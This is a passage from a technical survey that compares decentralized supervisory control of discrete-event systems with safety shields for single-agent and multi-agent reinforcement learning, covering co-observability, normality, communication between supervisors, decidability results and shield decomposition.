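Rudie and Wonham's 1992 paper poses a more manageable problem under the conjunctive rule. The designer gives two prefix-closed languages, a minimum behaviour A and a maximum behaviour E, and looks for supervisors that keep the plant's behaviour between them.

An algorithm can decide whether supervisors exist whose joint behaviour contains A and lies inside E, because there is always a smallest achievable behaviour that contains A, even when there is no largest one inside E. If A contains the string sσ, every supervisor that controls σ must permit it after s, and therefore after every string that looks the same to that supervisor. If each supervisor permits only the controllable events it must permit for this reason, their joint behaviour is the smallest one. If it lies inside E, these supervisors solve the problem, and otherwise there is no solution.

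For the carts, let E = {ε, a, b}. If A = {ε, a}, supervisor 1 has to permit a, but supervisor 2 can disable b, which keeps the result inside E. If A = {ε, a, b}, both supervisors have to permit their events, so both carts can enter and there is no solution. The designer uses A to choose between the two maximal solutions in advance. However, this construction gives the least permissive solution. Rudie and Willems also recall Tsitsiklis's result that, even for one supervisor, the general problem is intractable and only a special case has a polynomial-time test.

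The table compares the main cases.

| Question | Can an algorithm decide it? |
|---|---|
| Can supervisors achieve exactly K under the conjunctive rule? | yes |
| Can they keep a prefix-closed behaviour between A and E under this rule? | yes |
| Can they avoid blocking and complete only tasks in K under this rule? | no |
| Is K jointly observable to two or more observers? | no |
| The same, if K and the plant's language are prefix-closed | no for three or more; open for two in 2005 |
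| The same, if adjacent events that no observer can both see may always swap places | yes |

The last case excludes the tile plant, where each number has to follow its own word.

*Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, by Tripakis and Rudie, gives another decidable condition, which needs no central point. For every run, at least one observer must be able to tell whether the run is good or bad. When this condition holds, finite-state observers are enough. It is much stricter than joint observability, where the observers may need to combine their records.

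Pinchinat and Riedweg's *On the Architectures in Decentralized Supervisory Control* cites a proof that, when supervisors lack full observation, the conjunctive rule leads to undecidability even for very simple goals written in temporal logic. But if every supervisor observes every event, the paper's single procedure finds supervisors for a family of fusion rules. These include the conjunctive and disjunctive rules, and rules that forbid an event when a fixed number of supervisors vote against it.

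### Stronger conditions that have a best solution

Designers can also replace observability or co-observability with a stronger condition that is closed under union. The specification then has a largest part that meets the condition, though this part may be much smaller than what supervisors could achieve.

The oldest such condition is normality. A prefix-closed K is normal if

K = P⁻¹(P(K)) ∩ L,

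so a supervisor can always tell from its observations whether the plant has kept to K. Normality is closed under union because projecting the union of two languages gives the union of their projections, and the same is true of inverse projection. Wonham and colleagues note that computing the largest controllable and normal part takes exponential time in the worst case but is often feasible.

The drawback of normality is that a supervisor can only forbid events it observes. In the box example, the press must not close the box (c) once the left part is in (a). For a supervisor that observes only a, this rule is observable but not normal. Normality excludes the legal run a because it looks the same to the supervisor as the illegal run ac. Since a is uncontrollable, no behaviour is left.

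Cai, Zhang and Wonham introduced a less restrictive condition, relative observability, in 2015. It fixes a reference language C, usually the original specification. A smaller language K′ inside C is relatively observable if the following holds for all strings s and s′ that look the same to the supervisor, and every event σ:

if sσ ∈ K̄′, s′ ∈ C̄ and s′σ ∈ L, then s′σ ∈ K̄′.

Under ordinary observability, this comparison covers only strings s′ in K̄′. Relative observability is closed under union because C stays fixed when K′ grows. It is weaker than normality and lets a supervisor forbid unobservable events.

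Both conditions have decentralized versions. Co-normality requires normality with respect to each supervisor's observations separately. Relative co-observability applies the comparison with C to each supervisor and the events it controls. The table shows how much freedom each condition leaves in two examples.

| Condition | Two carts, room for one | Press must not close once the left part is in |
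|---|---|---|
| Observability or co-observability | one cart may enter; two maximal solutions | whole specification |
| Relative version | both carts stay out | whole specification |
| Normality or co-normality | no solution | no solution |

In the cart example, relative co-observability rules out b because C contains both ε and a, which supervisor 2 cannot distinguish. It rules out b even if the chosen solution never allows a. It also rules out a by the same argument, so the unique best solution under this condition is worse than either of the two maximal co-observable solutions.

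For larger examples, Wonham and colleagues describe relative observability as useful in practice and generally more permissive than normality. They also warn that relative co-observability is closed under union only under a severe restriction on the fusion rule.

### Dividing the goal into local rules

A goal that is not co-observable in the original, conjunctive sense may still be achievable if supervisors combine their decisions differently. Seow (2025) develops this idea in temporal logic, which describes how conditions change over time. Each specification consists of a safety rule that must always hold and a set of marked conditions that must keep recurring. The recurrence requirement is stronger than nonblocking.

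Seow divides P into local rules, one per supervisor, and combines them with "and" and "or". In an example adapted from Rudie and Wonham, the plant must not enter a certain state by either of two routes, one ending in event α and the other in event β. Supervisor 1 observes α and enforces a rule about the first route, while supervisor 2 observes β and enforces a rule about the second. The specification is the two rules joined by "and".

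Universal co-observability, Seow's general condition, requires roughly that some supervisor can always determine from its observations what the relevant combination of local rules implies for the next event. Using only "and" to combine the rules gives a counterpart of the conjunctive condition, and using only "or" gives one of the disjunctive condition. Seow proved that supervisors of this form exist if and only if P is universally co-observable and controllable in a sense that includes the recurring conditions. The local rules do not have to be individually controllable.

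This theorem covers many earlier architectures, but it does not show how to compute the supervisors. Seow notes that this temporal logic is in general neither a decidable nor an efficient basis for computing them. The combinations also exclude "not", so they cannot include the exclusive-or rule that would enforce "none or both" in the box example.

### Letting supervisors report events

If the supervisors can communicate, a designer may be able to keep the original specification. Komenda and Masopust's method adds events to what each supervisor observes until K is co-observable, using conditional decomposability to choose the events. It then works as follows:

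1. Project K and the plant onto each supervisor's enlarged set of events. The choice of events ensures that the projections of K recombine to give exactly K.
2. Compute a controllable behaviour for each supervisor from its own projections. If some events remain unobservable to everyone, this behaviour must also be normal, or at least observable if every controllable event is observable to some supervisor.
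3. Check that the local behaviours do not conflict, unless they are prefix-closed.

Their joint behaviour is then controllable, co-observable and contained in K. It is co-observable because any event that leaves the joint behaviour must also leave at least one local behaviour, whose supervisor has enough information to forbid the event.

In an example from the paper, supervisor 1 observes and controls a and c, while supervisor 2 observes and controls b and d. Event c is legal after ab and illegal after ba, but supervisor 1 observes only a in both cases. Reporting b to supervisor 1 solves the problem, and the resulting supervisors match the best single supervisor. In general, matching it requires further conditions, such as mutual controllability of the projected plants when K and the plant both divide exactly.

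The method assumes that a supervisor can forbid every controllable event it observes. For the carts, reporting b to supervisor 1 is enough to divide the specification. But supervisor 1 then has to keep cart 2, which it does not control, out of the zone once cart 1 is in it. Komenda and Masopust propose that supervisor 1 ask supervisor 2 to forbid b, so the supervisors exchange requests as well as observations.

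Not every supervisor needs to receive every reported event. In another example, four supervisors observe {a, e}, {b, e}, {c, f} and {d, f}. With one common set of reported events, all four would have to observe a, c, e and f. Komenda and Masopust instead group the supervisors that share events, so that only f is sent to every supervisor that doesn't already observe it. Event a is sent only to the second supervisor, and c only to the fourth. This adds a total of four events to the supervisors' observations, compared with ten for the common set.

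As in local synthesis, a supervisor can still be too strict if its projection omits events that another supervisor could use to prevent a danger. Komenda and Masopust show that such a supervisor can sometimes allow more than its part of the specification and rely on the other supervisor to prevent the danger. In their example, this recovers all of K. The designer then has to check that the joint behaviour stays inside K, and this check is PSPACE-complete in general.

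Reducing the specification K until it divides without any reports is not a practical alternative, because no algorithm can find a maximal part of K that divides this way, according to a proof cited by Komenda and Masopust.

### Sending fewer reports

A supervisor may need to report only some occurrences of an event. Suppose a press may close a box only when the box holds ten parts. If supervisor 1 observes the parts arriving and supervisor 2 controls the press, supervisor 1 can count the parts and report only the tenth.

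Huang (2005), in *Transition-based coobservability in Distributed Discrete-Event Systems*, treats each transition of the plant, rather than each event, as observable or unobservable to a supervisor. The corresponding version of co-observability, together with controllability, is necessary and sufficient for two supervisors to achieve a prefix-closed specification. Huang also gives a test for this condition and an algorithm for choosing which transitions to report.

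The reports must be consistent, meaning that a supervisor must treat two occurrences the same way if it cannot distinguish them. If a second feeder, which supervisor 1 does not observe, also put parts into the box, supervisor 1 would not know which part was the tenth and would need reports from elsewhere before it could send its own. Each new report can change what its recipient can distinguish, so Huang's algorithm repeats its check after adding reports.

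Finding the fewest reports is difficult because sending more of them can leave the recipient with less information. Suppose a machine has two modes that only supervisor 1 can distinguish, and event a occurs in both. Supervisor 2 can identify mode 2 from a report of a if supervisor 1 reports a only in that mode, but not if supervisor 1 reports it in both. A program that removes reports one at a time may stop too early, because removing one report may fail where removing two would work.

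Wonham and colleagues describe the design of communication protocols as extremely difficult, because the supervisors' control decisions and messages affect each other. Researchers have therefore often studied the simpler problem of giving supervisors enough information to distinguish certain pairs of states, without choosing control decisions at the same time. Others assign costs to sensors and messages and try to minimize the total.

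### When reports arrive late

Delays can make communication much less useful. According to Tripakis's survey, the observation problem is decidable when observers communicate over a network that delivers every message in order and within a bounded delay. If only a limited number of events can occur while a message is in transit, an observer is missing only a limited amount of recent information.

Wonham and colleagues, however, cite Tripakis for the claim that the general control problem is undecidable whether delays are bounded or unbounded. This claim is about controlling future behaviour, so it does not necessarily contradict the earlier statement, which is about identifying past behaviour. But it does mean that bounding the delays may not be enough to make supervisor synthesis decidable.

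Even very detailed messages do not guarantee decidability. In a related model, controllers have causal memory, meaning that whenever several processes share an event, their controllers exchange everything they know about the past. *Distributed Asynchronous Games with Causal Memory are Undecidable* (Gimbert, 2022) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether such controllers can bring every process to an accepting state, even with only six processes.

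## Is a shield for a learning agent a supervisor?

The problem is much easier when a single supervisor observes every event. Machine learning researchers use something very similar to such a supervisor, called a shield, to keep learning agents safe. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over time. After each action, it receives an observation of its environment and a numerical reward.

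Trial and error is a problem when some actions are dangerous. Penalties can discourage unsafe actions but do not guarantee that the agent avoids them, even after training. A shield is a runtime filter that restricts or replaces the agent's actions so that a safety specification holds during training and afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first shields, in 2015, were for reactive systems, which continually exchange inputs and outputs with their environment. Researchers adapted them to learning agents over the next three years.

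### How a shield is computed

One of these early papers, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, uses a hot water tank as its example. An agent controls the inflow valve and has to learn how to save energy, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The designer does know the following:

- The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry.
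- Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open.
- Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out.
- After the valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for at least three seconds.

The computation has five steps:

1. Model the environment as a finite automaton, called an abstraction. It can be much coarser than the real environment and contains no probabilities, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do.
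2. Translate the specification into a safety automaton, which reads the observations and actions and enters an error state when they break a rule.
3. Combine the two automata into a game between the environment and the agent. In each round the environment picks an observation and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state while the environment has kept to the abstraction.
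4. Compute the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with the error states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the game into a state already on the list. W contains the states that never join the list.
5. In state g, after observation l, permit the actions {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}, where δ(g, l, a) is the next state of the game.

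The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would commit the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could flow out in the three seconds after the valve closes.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield always leaves the agent at least one action and interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

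### How the two theories correspond

Each part of this construction has a counterpart in supervisory control.

| Shield | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Abstraction of the environment | Plant |
| Safety automaton | Automaton for the specification |
| Move of the environment | Uncontrollable event |
| Action of the agent | Controllable event |
| Winning region | States left after synthesis, which represent the supremal controllable sublanguage |
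| Removing an action from the agent's list | Disabling an event |
| Minimal interference | Maximal permissiveness |

To make the correspondence exact, a designer can treat the game as a plant in which uncontrollable observations and controllable actions alternate. If safety is the only requirement, a supervisor may leave the agent with no permitted action, since stopping breaks no safety rule. The designer can prevent this by marking only the states in which it is the environment's turn. A state in which the agent has to act but has no permitted action then cannot lead to a marked state, so synthesis deletes it. Synthesis then deletes every state from which an observation leads to a deleted one.

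These are the same deletions that produce the winning region. If the environment always has a move, the maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor therefore permits exactly the actions the shield permits. So a shield is a supervisor if it restricts a single agent's choices and is computed from a model without probabilities.

Both guarantees of permissiveness are relative to the model. A coarse abstraction can make a shield forbid actions that are safe in the real environment, just as the cart's local supervisor was too strict because its model left out the gate.

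Könighofer and colleagues also write that supervisory control theory can serve as a general framework for shielding, in which the shield is a high-level controller that disables some of a lower-level controller's actions. The 2017 paper's review of related work does not mention supervisory control, although its co-author Rüdiger Ehlers also worked on the main formal comparison of the two fields.

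### What the formal comparison proves

Shields come from reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science that builds systems automatically from logical specifications of their behaviour over time. The system must meet its specification whatever inputs the environment provides. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) connects this field to the most basic problem of supervisory control, in which one supervisor observes every event, the plant is finite, and runs are finite strings.

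Ehlers and colleagues first build the specification into the plant by taking the product of the plant with an automaton for the specification and marking the states that both automata mark. The remaining task is to find the most permissive nonblocking supervisor for this product. They prove that the events this supervisor allows depend only on the product's current state.

Next, they turn the plant into a game. In every plant state, the supervisor's options are to allow one of the possible controllable events or to allow none. The environment then executes either the allowed event or any uncontrollable event that is possible. For the machine from the 1989 survey, where only start and repair are controllable, the game looks like this:

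| State of the machine | Option | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | allow start | the machine starts working |
| Idle | allow nothing | it stays idle |
| Working | allow nothing | it finishes and becomes idle, or breaks down |
| Down | allow repair | it becomes idle |
| Down | allow nothing | it stays down |

A strategy keeps a nonempty set of options in each state. Keeping several options corresponds to enabling several events, and keeping only "allow nothing" corresponds to disabling every controllable event. The goal of the game is the formula AGEF *acc*, which expresses the nonblocking condition that the system can always still reach a marked state. The machine's strategy must therefore keep "allow repair", but it could leave the machine idle forever and still be nonblocking.

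The main theorem is that the most permissive nonblocking supervisor for the plant and the most permissive strategy for AGEF *acc* in the game correspond one to one. It includes a formula for translating each into the other. For a plant with n states and m controllable events, the game has on the order of n(m + 2) states, so the translation takes polynomial time.

This result translates a supervisory control problem into one special kind of synthesis problem, with an explicit plant, a particular goal and a requirement of maximal permissiveness, so it does not make the two fields equivalent. In reactive synthesis, any strategy that works is usually enough, because for many goals no most permissive strategy exists. Ehlers and colleagues left open the general problem of deciding whether a most permissive strategy exists and computing it if it does. The theorem does not cover several supervisors,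 partial observation or probabilities.

Ehlers and colleagues also pointed out that existing case studies had each used only one of the two frameworks. *Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control* (2019) later modelled two examples in both, using the synthesis tools TuLiP and Supremica.

### Where shields and supervisors differ

A supervisor may forbid every controllable event, but a shield has to leave the agent at least one action because the agent acts at every step. If no safe action exists, there is no shield, and Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements if possible. The difference disappears when the agent can wait safely. A car speeding towards a cliff cannot, so its shield has to make it slow down while there is still room to stop.

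This difference matters when rules are combined. Safety requirements never conflict in supervisory control, but only because a supervisor may let the system stop. Suppose a drone must turn left or right at a junction, and one shield forbids left while another forbids right. Each shield alone leaves the drone one action, but together they leave it none. Requiring an available action can therefore make safety rules conflict, just as requiring a reachable marked state can in supervisory control.

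Shields usually have no marked states for completed tasks, so a shielded agent may stay safe without ever finishing its task. The reward is supposed to make it finish, but a shield can help by keeping the task possible, for instance by preventing a delivery drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. This is the nonblocking condition in another form. Könighofer and colleagues explain that keeping the task possible can be enough to ensure that the drone arrives, if the agent keeps trying every permitted action from time to time. Without this assumption, the shield has to force certain actions, and it is hard to decide when, because a shield that intervenes too early may override an agent that would have finished the task by itself.

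A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, as a supervisor would. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and substitutes a safe action if the choice is unsafe. A supervisor in the basic theory cannot make this substitution, because it never makes an event happen. Both kinds of shield keep the agent inside the same winning region, so they are equally safe.

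A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. During training, however, it is unclear what the agent should learn from an action that the shield replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. Penalizing the agent for its unsafe choice does not guarantee that it will stop making that choice. Giving it the reward for the substitute action leaves it no reason to stop. Either way, the shield has to remain in place after training. Replacement is still in use. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) studies shields that check and adjust actions in continuous spaces, which many robots require.

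The models also treat time differently. In a discrete-event system, events occur one at a time, and an event the supervisor permits may not occur, because an uncontrollable event may happen first. A reinforcement learning agent acts at every step. When there are several agents, they all act at once, so their shield has to check combinations of actions.

A supervisor only permits events, while a reactive system produces outputs. For a single agent, this difference matters less than it seems. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019) point out in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* that it does not appear in the formal problems. A supervisor that enables exactly one controllable event at a time in effect chooses that event, and they use this to convert supervisors into reactive systems.

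### Random environments and learned models

A learning agent's environment is usually random. The shields described so far ignore the probabilities and guard against everything that could happen, as supervisors do. This can be far too cautious. If a sensor fails once in a million steps, a shield that guards against a failure at every step might leave the agent with no safe action.

Probabilistic shields accept a small risk. They permit an action if the agent could keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε by acting as safely as possible afterwards. Computing these probabilities takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and h.

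However, actions that are acceptable one at a time can add up to too much risk. Suppose that action A is safe, action B causes an accident with probability 6%, and the risk over four steps should be at most 10%. The shield permits B at every step, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that chooses B all four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22%.

A filter with memory could permit B only once, like the printer supervisor that counts breakdowns. Könighofer and colleagues discuss this alternative but prefer to judge each step separately. Filters that take past risks into account are hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court, 2025) describes a method that adds information to the model's states and restricts the actions accordingly. The method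 gives a strict guarantee during training and testing, as long as the safety-related part of the model is known.

Könighofer and colleagues simulated a drone that had to deliver a package while wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5%. They compared shields with risk thresholds of 0, 3% and 5% over 20 steps. With a threshold of 0, the drone took a long detour around a building. With the other two thresholds, it flew between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with a threshold of 0 or no shield.

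Any shield depends on its model, so it does not keep the agent out of a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. A supervisor's guarantee likewise covers only what its plant model allows, but engineers usually build that model from machines whose possible events they know. For a learning agent, there may be no model to start from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with shields that adapt.

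A learning method that converges without a shield also converges with a fixed one, because the shield and the environment together form another environment of the same kind. This argument does not apply, however, if the shield changes while the agent is learning.

### Goals about infinite behaviour

Some systems are meant to run forever and have goals about infinite runs, such as "every request eventually receives an answer". Schmuck and colleagues note that a most permissive supervisor may not exist for these goals.

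Suppose a robot can patrol between two rooms or go to a charging station, and it must eventually reach the station. One supervisor allows at most one round of patrol, another allows at most two, and so on. All of them achieve the goal, and each is more permissive than the one before. A supervisor that allowed everything that any of them allows would have to permit another round after any number of rounds, so the robot could patrol forever and never reach the station.

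Controllability is still closed under union here, but a supervisor decides after finitely many events. If it permits every finite beginning of an infinite run, it permits the whole run. The union of all the solutions may contain every finite beginning of the endless patrol but not the patrol itself, in which case no supervisor can achieve exactly that union.

If the problem has any solution, a most permissive supervisor exists whenever every run of the plant that violates the goal does so irreparably after finitely many events. Safety goals always meet this condition, so shields for them can be minimally restrictive. The plant can also make the condition hold. For example, if the model of the robot already rules out endless patrols, the supervisor does not have to forbid anything.

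The two fields also treat such assumptions about the plant differently. In reactive synthesis, the usual specification is "if the environment meets its assumption, the system meets its goal". A system can satisfy this by preventing the environment from meeting the assumption. For example, if a depot must keep delivering parcels as long as customers keep bringing them, a controller that locks the door satisfies the specification without delivering anything. Supervisory control rules this out by requiring a form of nonconflict, which means that whatever has happened so far, the plant must still be able to meet its assumption while the supervisor is running.

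Schmuck and colleagues proved that a solution to the supervisory control problem always yields a solution to the corresponding synthesis problem. The converse requires extra conditions. One sufficient condition is that the plant's assumption concerns only safety, meaning that an infinite run meets it whenever all the run's finite beginnings are possible. In that case, one problem has a solution exactly when the other does.

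*Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) translates the general case of supervisory control into obliging games, in which a player must achieve its own goal and always leave the opponent a way to achieve another. Ordinary reactive synthesis on a larger game can solve these games. John Thistle had published an algorithm for the general problem in 1995, but Majumdar and Schmuck knew of no implementation and attributed the lack of one to the complexity of the algorithm's operations.

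## Which results on composition did shields for several agents arrive at again?

A shield can treat a team of agents as one agent whose actions are combinations of individual actions. This centralized shield is an ordinary supervisor, and it becomes too large to compute for the same reason as a single supervisor for a large plant. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) introduced shields for several learning agents in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They could compute a centralized shield for two agents on their small grid maps, but not for more. A centralized shield also needs constant communication, because whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others are about to do.

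Researchers who divided shields among agents met most of the obstacles that control theorists had met decades earlier. Some of these researchers knew the older work well, including Ehlers, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, and Tripakis, who co-wrote two of the main papers on dividing shields.

| Older result | Counterpart for shields | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Two supervisors can each be nonblocking and still block together | Two shields can leave an agent no common action | special case |
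| Supervisors with different observations can enforce only co-observable specifications | Agents that choose at the same time need permissions that combine freely | special case |
| A specification may have no largest co-observable part | A set of safe joint actions may have several maximal divisions | special case |
| No algorithm can always decide whether decentralized supervisors exist | Shields without memory always allow an exhaustive search | the theorem does not apply |
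| Subsystems that respect an interface can be checked separately | Agents can rely on promises about one another's behaviour | similar idea with a separate origin |

### Filters that leave no common action

Two nonblocking supervisors are nonblocking together exactly when the languages they enforce are nonconflicting. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) use a one-step version of this condition in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. The combination of two shields permits only the actions that both permit, and the shields are compatible if this leaves at least one action in every state. The two shields for the drone at a junction, for example, are incompatible.

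If the designer again marks the environment's turns, compatibility and nonconflict nearly match, because a system under both shields can get stuck only where the shields allow the agent no common action. Compatibility is slightly stricter because it also covers states that the combined system never reaches. Brorholt and colleagues don't cite Ramadge and Wonham, and start instead from game theory and methods for proving programs correct.

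Shields that cover different places can also conflict. To handle more agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided each grid map into blocks of 3 × 3 cells and gave each block a *factored* shield, which monitors whichever agents are in the block. To cross a border, an agent needs permission from one shield to leave and from the other to join. If either permission is denied, the agent takes the default action of staying where it is. This resolves every conflict as long as staying is safe, but a car at speed cannot stay where it is.

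The rule can still make agents wait for one another. A shield cannot assume that an agent will cross into a neighbouring block, because the neighbouring shield may reject the move. No other agent may therefore enter that agent's cell until it has left. Suppose four agents occupy the four cells around a corner where four blocks meet, and each wants to move one cell clockwise. A centralized shield could let all four move at once. Factored shields let none of them move, because each shield has to allow for its own agent staying put and so rejects the move into that agent's cell.

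This is another form of the deadlock with the two users and two resources. If one agent has a free cell to step back into, the system is technically nonblocking, but the agents still wait as long as each keeps attempting the same move.

In the experiments, agents with factored shields took more steps to reach their targets than agents with a centralized shield on all four grid maps. The largest relative difference was 14.0 steps with factored shields versus 12.0 with a centralized shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that delays at the borders may be one reason for the weaker results. However, factored shields worked for four agents in two navigation tasks. During 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, while shielded agents never collided.

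The default action serves part of a coordinator's purpose without any computation, but it guarantees only safety. A coordinator computed from models of neighbouring blocks could also keep the agents able to finish. Brorholt and colleagues describe a later alternative, dynamic shields, which merge the shields of nearby agents. Dynamic shields do not guarantee safety indefinitely because they look only a fixed number of steps ahead.

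### Permissions that combine freely

Agents that cannot communicate need separate permissions. In 2022, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identified two properties that make this possible:

- A shield is *Cartesian* if the safe joint actions are exactly the combinations of the agents' individually permitted actions.
- A shield is *unambiguous* if each agent can work out the shield's next state without knowing which actions the others took.

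A rule that an even number of agents must press a button is not Cartesian, because whether one agent may press it depends on how many of the others do.

The Cartesian property is co-observability stated in different terms. The argument below is an inference from the two sets of definitions, not a theorem taken from either literature. It treats a simultaneous choice as two successive events, each hidden from the other agent.

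Suppose two agents both know the current state. Let A₁ and A₂ be their sets of actions, and let S ⊆ A₁ × A₂ be the set of safe joint actions. Let S₁ be the set of agent 1's actions that occur in at least one pair in S, and define S₂ likewise for agent 2.

1. Write the round as agent 1's action a₁ followed by agent 2's action a₂. Each agent observes and controls only its own action.
2. The specification allows a₁ if a₁ is in S₁. It then allows a₂ if the pair (a₁, a₂) is in S.
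3. Agent 1's supervisor can always forbid the actions outside S₁, because it knows the state.
4. Suppose a₁ is in S₁ but (a₁, a₂) is unsafe. Only agent 2's supervisor can forbid a₂, and it has not observed a₁. Co-observability therefore requires that a₂ be illegal after every legal choice by agent 1, which means that a₂ is not in S₂.
5. So whenever a₁ is in S₁ and a₂ is in S₂, the pair must be safe. In symbols, S₁ × S₂ ⊆ S.

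The reverse inclusion always holds, so the specification for this round is co-observable if and only if

S = S₁ × S₂,

which is the Cartesian property. Writing agent 2's action first gives the same condition, and the argument extends to any number of agents. The older formula for decomposability, which applies here because each agent observes exactly the actions it controls, reduces to the same equation.

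The other fusion rules do not help shields because only one supervisor can forbid any given action, so there are no decisions to combine. If two agents have to make the same choice, so that S = {(0, 0), (1, 1)}, no fusion rule, including exclusive-or, can enforce the specification without restricting it further.

Over several rounds, the agents also need enough information about the state. If a shield is both Cartesian and unambiguous, every agent can tell which state the shield is in, so the whole specification is co-observable. The converse fails because an agent does not need to distinguish two states if the same actions are right in both. The 2022 method still rejects actions that would make the next state ambiguous, so it can forbid more than co-observability requires.

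This is a special case of the older theorem, but "rediscovery" is too strong a word for it. The 2022 paper does not cite Ramadge and Wonham, although it mentions undecidability results for related control problems. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) does cite Ramadge and Wonham, and describes decentralized shield synthesis as essentially decentralized controller synthesis. Neither paper cites Rudie and Wonham's work on co-observability.

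### Several maximal divisions and no best one

Most useful sets of safe joint actions are not Cartesian products, so a designer has to give something up. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) begins with the smallest example, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe.

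| How the designer divides the permissions | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Safe pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action must be safe whatever the other agent does | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 has priority | 0 or 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 2 has priority | 0 | 0 or 1 | 2 |

The last two rows are both maximal. Their union is the full safe set, which is not Cartesian, so there is no best division.

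This is the two-cart example again, with 1 for entering and 0 for waiting. The first row matches the solution under relative co-observability. The example also supports Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 warning about simultaneous events. In 2024, Melcer and colleagues used a set of three safe pairs with the same structure and noted that it has exactly two maximal divisions.

The number of maximal divisions can grow quickly. Suppose two agents each pick one of five rooms and must not pick the same one. A division is safe if the agents' lists of allowed rooms do not overlap, and maximal if the lists also cover all five rooms. There are 2⁵ − 2 = 30 maximal divisions in which neither list is empty. Even the best of these, which give one agent two rooms and the other three, allow only 6 of the 20 safe pairs.

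The 2022 method finds one maximal division greedily. For each state of a centralized shield and each observation:

1. It picks any safe joint action and permits each agent its part of it.
2. It goes through the agents' remaining actions one at a time.
3. It adds an action if every combination with the other agents' permitted actions is safe and the next state stays unambiguous.

In the example above, suppose the method starts with (0, 0) and considers agent 1 first. It adds 1 to agent 1's list and must then reject 1 for agent 2. Melcer and colleagues call this giving one agent "right of way". If the centralized shield is Cartesian and unambiguous, the method keeps every joint action that the shield allows.

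The tests used two tasks in which each of two agents has five actions, giving 25 joint actions. In the first, the agents must cross a grid without colliding. In the second, they have momentum and must also stay within 10 units of each other.

| Average number of joint actions permitted | Grid | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized shield | 23.30 | 21.67 |
| Divided shield | 22.07 | 20.81 |
| One fixed joint action per state | 1 | 1 |

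Melcer and colleagues conclude that the divided shield is not much more restrictive than the undivided one, but nearly all joint actions were safe to begin with. On the grid, safety rules out an average of 1.70 joint actions and the division rules out another 1.23, which is large by comparison. The extra restrictions apply mainly when the agents are close together.

The agents earned similar rewards with centralized and decentralized shields in most of the grid tests. Computing the centralized shield for the grid took about five minutes, and dividing it took under 30 seconds. Because the centralized shield must still be computed first, the method removes the need for communication but not the state explosion. Before duplicate and unreachable states were removed, the centralized shields had 71,130 states for the grid and 170,348 for the momentum task.

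### When the agents observe different things

The 2022 method assumes that all agents share the observations that matter for safety. If they don't, a division that works in each state separately may fail overall. In an example from the 2024 paper, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart.

If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 needs a different action in each state, but it can't tell the two states apart. If the designer fixes agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can adapt. Both ways of dividing the permissions are maximal in each state, so the designer has to consider all the states together to choose between them.

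Melcer and colleagues list every maximal division for each state. Their procedure starts with a division that permits everything. Whenever a division contains an unsafe pair, the procedure replaces it with two smaller ones, removing agent 1's action from one and agent 2's action from the other. It discards any division that lies inside another. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, then makes the choice under three conditions:

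- Every state has exactly one chosen division.
- If that division denies an agent an action, the agent's shield forbids the action under every observation that is possible in that state.
- Every agent has at least one permitted action for every observation.

The hardest test was Flashlight, in which two agents must move at every step and can observe only adjacent squares. Each can switch on a light that reveals the other agent up to five squares away, but the light lasts one step and then has to recharge. The 2022 method and a simpler one that picks divisions without regard to other states both failed. The SAT-based method found a shield for a 6 × 6 grid in under 0.1 seconds.

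It can also let the shields use the last few observations. This took 3 seconds with one earlier observation and 273 seconds with two, when the solver had almost 26 million variables. The table gives the average reward for the 6 × 6 grid with random starting positions.

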